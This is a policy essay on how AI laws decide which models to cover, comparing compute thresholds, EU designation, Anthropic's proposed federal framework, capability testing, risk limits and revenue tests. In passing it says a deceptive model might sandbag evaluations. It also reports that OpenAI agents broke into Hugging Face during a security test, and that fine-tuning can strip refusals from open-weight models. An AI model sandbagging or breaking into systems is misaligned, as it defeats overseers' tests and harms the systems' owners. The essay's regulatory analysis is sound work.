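Lawyers faced this problem long before compute thresholds existed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article in the Duke Law Journal, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles this before people act, whereas a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves it for a court to decide afterwards. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, while the May clause in SB 1047 was much closer to a standard.

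Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write, because officials have to settle the details in advance, but less to use, because people don't have to predict what a court would decide and courts don't have to work it out in each case. Rules therefore do better when the same situation comes up often, since they only have to be written once, and standards do better when cases are rare and varied. People may also decide that legal advice isn't worth the price and guess what a standard requires. A crude rule that everyone knows can then guide them better than an accurate standard that they misjudge.

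Most people who develop or modify AI models need to know that the law doesn't apply to them, and a numerical threshold lets them check immediately. The people who made the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, for example, shouldn't have to hire a lawyer to find out. The argument for a standard applies only to the few dozen models near the frontier, because it depends on the models being few and very different from one another.

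The answer also depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crude number covers 6 harmless models which a more accurate standard would exempt, and that both cover the same risky ones. Under the standard, 30 developers each spend $300,000 finding out whether the law applies. The number is cheaper if the wasted duties cost less than this advice:

6 × D < 30 × $0.3 million, so D < $1.5 million

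The amount wasted depends on what the duties cost for each model. If developers only have to publish a report, at $1 million per model, the numerical threshold wastes $6 million and the standard wastes $9 million, so the threshold is better. The threshold wastes $60 million if developers have to pay $10 million per model for audits and security, and $1.2 billion if they have to delay release at a cost of $200 million per model.

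This calculation leaves out missed risks. If the standard would also cover one risky model that the numerical threshold misses, and covering it prevents even $10 million of expected harm, the standard is also better under the lightest duties. But a developer that must judge for itself whether a vague standard applies may convince itself that its risky model is exempt.

Heavy duties also make vagueness more expensive. A company that can't tell whether it faces a $200 million delay will spend far more than $300,000 on advice, and may drop a harmless project. Severe measures therefore call for an official decision about each model, which can be both accurate and certain in a way that a crude number or a vague phrase can't. The criteria may be broad, but the developer knows its duties once it receives the decision. Such decisions take time and staff, so a regulator can make them only for a small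 group of models and first needs an easy way to find that group. Heim and Koessler arrive at the same two-step arrangement by starting from the weakness of compute as a proxy.

### Five designs compared

| Design | Risk-tracking | Resilience | Clarity | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pre-training line | Weak: misses reinforcement learning, which can change capability a great deal | Weak: developers can move compute to later stages | Strong: developers choose the size of the run before it starts | Weak: someone has to change the number |
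| Fixed cumulative line | Fair: includes later stages, but not better methods | Fair: moving compute between stages gains nothing, but inference doesn't count | Fair: developers may disagree about data and teacher models | Weak: someone has to change the number and keep the counting rule current |
| Effective compute | Good if the efficiency factor is right, poor if it is wrong | Fair: adjusts for common methods, but a developer with better methods than average can still escape | Weak: plausible factors give very different totals | Good: the number can stay, but officials have to update the factor |
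| Line relative to the frontier | Good for finding the largest models, poor for a fixed level of danger | Weak: leading developers can influence the line by what they disclose | Weak: another company's run can change a developer's status | Strong: adjusts without a vote |
| EU presumption and designation | Good: officials can correct mistakes in both directions | Good: staying below the number doesn't guarantee exemption | Good above the line, less certain just below it | Good: officials can deal with single models while the number is out of date |

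A threshold on pre-training compute is useful for giving the regulator early notice, because developers know that figure first, but for little else. A fixed threshold on cumulative compute is the best choice for a legislature that imposes light duties and has no large agency, as is roughly the case in the American states. Effective compute is more useful as evidence in a review than as a legal definition, because a company just above the threshold could always dispute the factor used to adjust for algorithmic efficiency. A relative threshold works for a regulator that wants to study the newest models and doesn't mind which older ones drop out of coverage.

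The EU's design scores well across the table, but only if its regulator does a good deal of work.

### What the EU's design solves and what it costs

The AI Act classifies models by the compute threshold by default but allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it has to provide evidence that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

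An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider in these decisions, including the model's size, the quality and amount of its data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union has a high impact on the market. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

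This largely removes the conflict between risk-tracking and clarity for developers above the threshold. They know that the law covers them until the Commission decides otherwise, and the Commission can still exempt a model that the threshold wrongly caught. This approach also gives developers less reason to stay just below the threshold, since a company that kept its run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could still receive a designation. It adds no vague wording for developers to interpret. SB 1047's May clause would have made each developer judge its own model's performance, whereas in the EU the Commission makes that judgement, and a developer below the threshold has no top-tier duties until the Commission designates its model.

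Designating individual models also reduces the pressure to keep changing the threshold. If a new method makes one small model unusually dangerous, the Commission can designate that model without disrupting other developers' plans.

The work falls mainly on the regulator. Developers above the threshold have to report themselves, but the Commission has to find the risky models below it. It can ask for their compute figures, but it can't tell from a low figure which models are dangerous. If 40 developers submitted rebuttals and each took two staff-months to assess, the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit would spend 80 of its 432 staff-months a year on them, which is manageable. The time needed to search the smaller models has no clear upper limit, because nobody knows how many there are.

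Relying on evidence of unusual capability also causes delay, because that evidence usually becomes available when the model is finished, and often when people are already using it. If anyone can download the model's weights, a designation at that point comes too late to prevent copying.

Officials also have to be willing to use the power and able to defend it in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the US Congress applied stricter supervision to banks above a fixed size and let a council of regulators designate other financial companies for it one at a time. The council designated four: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and a federal judge threw out its designation in 2016. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. Congress had raised the size threshold for banks by then, but the stricter supervision still applied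 automatically to every bank above it.

### The American dispute over 10^25

Congress has no compute threshold in force, and in 2026 a dispute began over whether a federal one should be at 10^25 or 10^26. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower number, together with a test of company size. The framework covers a developer only if it does both of the following:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute;
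- it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic says it chose the thresholds to capture very large developers, based on its current understanding of what it takes to train potentially dangerous models. It adds that those requirements may fall, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Anthropic had already listed the compute threshold in SB 53 among the areas to build on when it endorsed the law.

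In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

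According to EconoTimes, Sacks added on 30 November that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $50 million and 1% at a company earning $500 million. But the framework would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion on research, in which case $5 million would hardly matter. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. Sacks's objection therefore applies to few start-ups under the framework, though it would apply in full to a bill that kept the compute threshold and dropped the size test.

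At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, and the price falls every year. Any company that passes the size test can easily afford that, so before long the definition will cover nearly every large company that trains a sizeable model of its own. How many companies that includes will depend largely on what "AI-derived revenue" means. If it means sales of AI models and chatbots, few companies will exceed $500 million. If it also includes revenue from advertising and software that AI has improved, many will, and Sacks's prediction becomes much more plausible. Under a narrow reading, companies have a reason to relabel their revenue, so resilience and clarity conflict here too.

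The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a rival proposal, also uses a size test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it keeps the states' 10^26 compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold for every frontier developer. If the two proposals' size tests were the same, the choice of compute threshold would affect only companies that meet the size test and whose largest model falls between 10^25 and 10^26. That group is much smaller than one would expect from the public argument.

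Whether the law should cover those companies depends on its purpose. Sacks compares the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the compute used to train the largest models, and by that measure it is low. Anthropic is concerned with the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which falls as methods improve. Four days after Sacks's remarks, McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. This also weakens Sacks's comparison, because some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not 100 times.

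A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be harder to avoid than one of 10^26. On the scaling curve used earlier, a developer that had planned a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could stay below 10^26 by letting its loss above the floor rise from 0.18 to 0.20. To stay below 10^25, it would have to let that loss rise to 0.28, about five times the increase. Disagreements about what counts toward the threshold would also matter less at the frontier, because a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP is far above 10^25 under any reasonable method of counting. They would matter more for models near 10^25, but the size test would exempt many of the developers least able to pay for advice.

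Sacks's concern about established companies gaining an advantage also casts doubt on Anthropic's motives, since the company can afford the duties it recommends. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. The changes in Anthropic's proposals partly support his claim. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal, mentioned a possible revenue cut-off of around $100 million, while the 2026 framework exempts companies with up to five times that revenue. Anthropic would also bring more of its own models under the law.

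The framework's duties are heavier than a notice to the government. Covered developers would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme. They would need a system card, which describes a model's capabilities and tests, only when they released a model with materially greater capabilities than their earlier ones in a listed area of risk, or with materially weaker safeguards. A large company with an unremarkable model would therefore still have substantial work, though less for each new release.

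The most severe measure, blocking a model, would require more than crossing the 10^25 compute threshold. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users.

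That fits the case for individual decisions about severe measures, but Hashim thinks the bill makes it too hard to block a dangerous model. Cimino defended a demanding test as protection against abuse of the power to halt a model, but accepted that the test can't be so demanding that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that the government should take the model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. Kaplow's comparison of costs partly supports Mowshowitz, since waiting for a careful decision is worthwhile only if the harm during the wait is smaller than the harm from a mistaken order. A short emergency order with a quick hearing afterwards would limit both harms.

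Flexibility is harder to judge. Anthropic's framework calls for an agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. According to Hashim, the draft bill would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and it would override state laws on frontier AI. Those limits concern the duties more than the threshold, but they make a wrong threshold more serious. A state can now lower its own threshold if 10^26 turns out to be too high. If federal law displaced the state thresholds, a mistake in the federal one would apply nationwide until the federal government corrected it.

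The size test addresses Sacks's objection, but it also creates the largest gap in Anthropic's definition. A company with $20 million in revenue and unusually good methods could train a model as dangerous as a large competitor's and have no duties. Congress could deal with this by giving an agency a power like the European Commission's, so that it could require testing of a particular model whatever the developer's size. Small companies would have nothing to calculate and no duties until they received a decision from the agency, though the agency would need enough staff to notice the model.

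## Would another trigger meet the criteria better?

A test result, a risk estimate, the number of users or the developer's size could trigger a law's duties instead of the amount of compute. Each of these does better than compute on at least one of the four criteria.

| Trigger | Risk-tracking | Resilience | Clarity | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Better than compute | Weak: a developer can make its model underperform | Weak: no agreed tests and no result before training | Good: efficient training doesn't affect the result, but old tests need replacing |
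| Risk estimates | Best in principle, unreliable in practice | Weak: companies gain from low estimates | Weak: experts disagree widely | Good: estimates can allow for new defences |
| Number of users | Good for failures that reach many people, poor for misuse by a few | Fair: services keep records, but nobody can count the users of a downloaded model | Fair after release, none before | Fair: the number needs revising as AI use grows |
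| Developer revenue | Poor | Fair: counting affiliates closes the easiest gap | Strong: companies already keep accounts | Fair: the number needs adjusting for inflation |
| Research spending | Fair: finds companies near the frontier | Fair: companies can move or reclassify costs | Fair: depends on accounting rules | Fair: companies change more slowly than models |

### Testing what a model can do

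Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 and asked whether to assess actual risks instead. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

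His warning about smaller models has proved fairly accurate. The Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP aren't specialised, but some of them advanced the frontier, and the bill's threshold would not have covered them.

Capability tests are the most developed way to act on his suggestion. Testers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Test results reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, better data and distillation, and regulators don't have to decide which operations count toward a compute total.

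Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) therefore asks Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, write and regularly update a definition based on the relevant capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already uses a non-legal definition of this kind, which counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with the technology, but developers can apply it only once a model is finished and can be compared with everyone else's. It would also leave out a protein-design model that does badly on general tests.

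Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, replied to Newsom that regulators still need some way to choose which models to test. Testing every new model would take thousands of evaluations, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. It would also produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 10,000 models in a year and 10 are dangerous. A test catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless models:

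0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false alarms

Fewer than 1 in 20 of the flagged models would be dangerous. If a compute threshold first limited testing to 50 models, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, the same test would flag about 7 of those 8 and only 1 harmless model. But nobody would test the other 2 dangerous models, the mistake Newsom worried about.

Heim and Koessler add that capability tests come late, since forecasts of what a model will be able to do are unreliable. Researchers also disagree about what an adequate test is, and small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Developers can choose favourable tests or design a model to underperform deliberately, known as sandbagging, and a deceptive model might sandbag on its own.

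A test also can't prove that a capability is absent. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a working cyberattack from a model and fail every time. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would still pass this test about one time in twenty:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Someone who later made 1,000 attempts with that model could expect about 10 successes, and more if they found a better way to ask.

Using dangerous capabilities as the trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this especially harmful because the public depends on AI companies for much of what it knows about the risks. A developer can easily avoid finding out whether its model can help design a virus, but it will inevitably know roughly how much compute it used.

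### Government testing in 2026

Government testing has expanded considerably since the veto. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June made participation voluntary. CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, by agreement with developers.

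These agreements partly address the objection about timing, because officials can learn about a dangerous ability before the public can use it, though still not before training begins. The Mythos case also supports Newsom's position, because the government responded to what the model could do and not to its compute.

It is much less clear that the agreements have produced a standard developers can rely on. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, a developer could pass every test it knows about and still not know whether it may release its model.

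Legislators disagree about whether to require outside testing. According to CSIS, lawmakers in New York and California removed a requirement for outside evaluation from their bills, while Illinois kept one. When a company publishes results about its own model, readers must take them largely on trust. Ansari found that major AI providers publish evaluation results, but none offers cryptographic proof that it ran the stated test on the stated model. Testing can also do harm, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a security evaluation at the time.

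### Estimating the risk

A law could go further and limit the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues consider this more principled because it makes someone decide openly how much harm is acceptable. It can also help companies divide their safety work sensibly among different dangers, and makes it harder for them to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing it. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

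In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say their best guess at the ideal system is a maximum risk level enforced by independent assessors. This limit would reward a company for switching to a safer training method that used ten times as much compute. A compute threshold penalizes the switch, because the extra compute could bring the safer model under the law.

As an example, they suggest that companies might have to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, below 1% per month. Over a year, a company at that limit would create a risk of:

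1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

If five companies each ran that risk independently, the total would be:

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

The figure is only an illustration, but few people would accept either total. A risk limit therefore has to specify the period it covers and whether it applies to each company or to all companies combined.

Nobody could check the estimates against experience either. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, a year without a catastrophe would be likely under both estimates, so it would barely help show which was right. Companies would prefer the assessor with the lower estimate. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this subjectivity makes the system vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

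Koessler and colleagues would mainly use risk limits indirectly. Officials would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out how a model could cause harm, and estimate which capabilities would push the risk above that level. Companies would then test for those capabilities. This approach suits uncertain estimates, because officials can debate them in advance and don't have to defend a new one for every model.

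### Counting users

The number of users indicates how many people a failure could affect. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose it as a trigger, but they give a good reason to care about it. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on one AI system, an attack that makes it malfunction could do enormous damage, even if the underlying model has no dangerous skills. A user threshold would also partly meet Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI.

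User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because one user is enough to build a weapon. They also miss models that developers use only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets. The number of users is unknown before release, and it may stay unknown if the developer publishes the weights, since one download can lead to a single user or to a service with millions.

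But the number is easy to establish and hard to hide for a popular online service. A trigger based on it would suit duties that can reasonably begin after launch, such as monitoring a widely used system for attacks and failures.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to apply mainly to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on work toward broadly capable models counts.

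They compare AI companies with banks. A manufacturer's actions usually don't make a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Many of the dangers of AI also arise outside any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also combine a skilled autonomous agent with a weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge, creating a risk that neither model poses alone.

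A company trigger also avoids disputes about which operations count as training and when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any of its systems, however it divided them into models.

Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, company-level rules would miss those models, and they admit they have no very good answer to this problem.

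The spending trigger is also less clear than it looks. Suppose that in one year a company spends $300 million on research and buys $2 billion of chips that it expects to use for four years. Its spending that year is $2.3 billion if the whole purchase counts at once, but $800 million if the cost is spread over four years, so the accounting rule could determine whether the law covers the company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* says that accounting rules also shouldn't discourage companies from reducing risk. A spending threshold could discourage safety testing if the cost of the tests counted toward the total.

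Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That may be too optimistic, since a company whose compute spending grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, would go from spending $100 million to $1 billion in about 20 months.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer thresholds based on compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary a lot. A threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and they think compute currently meets those requirements best. They would often rather exempt small companies that a law burdens too much than change the threshold for everyone.

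The two proposals suit different duties. Whether a model needs testing before release depends on the model, while the need to vet staff and protect trade secrets depends on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step a mixed approach in which training one large model would bring the developer's other activities under the law.

### How the states add revenue

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use compute to decide which developers to cover and revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties. Revenue is a poor measure of danger. According to JD Supra, California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large company therefore counts as a large developer, while an independent one with billions of dollars from investors but few customers does not. A company whose revenue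 rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's original act had a minimum compute cost and also covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. Covering distilled models had been a safeguard against under-inclusion.

Under current laws, a company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties. If it reaches the same capability with 8 × 10^25 operations, it has no duties under either law. A company with $50 billion in revenue also has none if all its models stay below 10^26 operations.

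The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would also vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering an industry self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. That approach would still need a trigger, because someone would have to define a frontier developer.

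### Rules for inference

Rules could also apply to inference, the use of a finished model. In September 2026, Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, mainly using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These methods include recording how many tokens each customer uses, confirming that a provider ran the model it claimed to run, blocking dangerous answers and suspending accounts. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Two others might be ready in two to three years, and two need more research. The last, measuring the power and cost of each query for regulatory purposes, is speculative.

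Commercial use doesn't mean that a mechanism is strong enough for regulation. Ansari gives Anthropic's limits on customers as 50 requests a minute in its first tier and 4,000 in its fourth. Suppose someone wants answers to 1,000 difficult questions and makes 300 attempts at each:

1,000 × 300 = 300,000 requests

These would take about four days at the lower limit and 75 minutes at the higher one. Such limits help a provider manage its capacity, but they would hardly slow someone who needs only a few good answers. A regulator could require lower limits, though this would somewhat inconvenience ordinary customers.

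Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, but only 3 against users with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own computers.

The same problem affects open-weight models, which anyone can download. A person who runs one at home has no provider to count requests, filter answers or suspend an account, and can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in refusals. If a company hosts the model, filters outside the model can still work after fine-tuning. For private use, Ansari would rely instead on controls over the hardware.

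Inference rules still need a trigger, because regulators must decide which services they cover. Inference compute would have much the same weakness as training compute, since better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. A rule that covered every large hosting service would be clearer and wouldn't depend on how the developer trained the model. For hosted models, it would work well alongside a training threshold, but it would do little about dangerous models that people run privately.

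### Joining triggers with AND or OR

Requiring a model to meet a second trigger as well as the first can only narrow coverage, by excluding harmless models for example, so catching risky models that the first trigger misses requires making the second an alternative. The final version of SB 1047 joined compute and cost with "and", while the May 2024 draft joined compute and expected performance with "or", which can only widen coverage.

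In the earlier example, 6 of 20 models were risky, and the compute threshold covered 8 models, including 5 of the risky ones. Suppose companies above the revenue limit made 5 of those 8 models, including 4 risky ones. Suppose also that a capability test run on all 20 models would flag 5 of the 6 risky ones, including the one below the compute threshold. It would also flag one harmless model below the threshold. The risky model that the test would miss is above the threshold and comes from a company above the revenue limit.

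| Rule | Models covered | Risky models covered | Harmless models covered | Risky models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Capability alone | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute AND revenue | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Compute OR capability | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Compute AND capability | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (Compute AND revenue) OR capability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the revenue condition cuts the harmless models covered from 3 to 1, but it also excludes a small company's risky model. Adding the capability alternative extends coverage to the risky model that the compute threshold missed, along with one more harmless model.

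"Or" works best when the two triggers miss different models. Compute and the capability test each miss one risky model in six. If their misses were independent, an "or" rule would miss 1 in 36 on average, while an "and" rule would miss 11 in 36. The gain from "or" is probably smaller in practice, because an obscure model trained with little compute is also less likely to get a thorough test.

The right combination also depends on the duty. In the example, "compute AND capability" covers no harmless models, so it suits expensive safeguards, as long as lighter duties such as testing apply to every model above the compute threshold. "Compute OR capability" suits those lighter duties, because applying them to an extra harmless model adds little burden. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a broader use of "or", with one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks. This could cover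 a small biological model without lowering the threshold for chatbots.

A designation power like the EU's would keep a capability alternative clear for developers, but officials can designate only models that someone has examined.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only with measures closer to risk. It suggests that combining compute with test results might reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other. The last rule in the table reduces both kinds compared with compute alone. But to apply it, the regulator would have to test the 15 models that "compute AND revenue" leaves out, and would find 3 more to cover, 2 of them risky.
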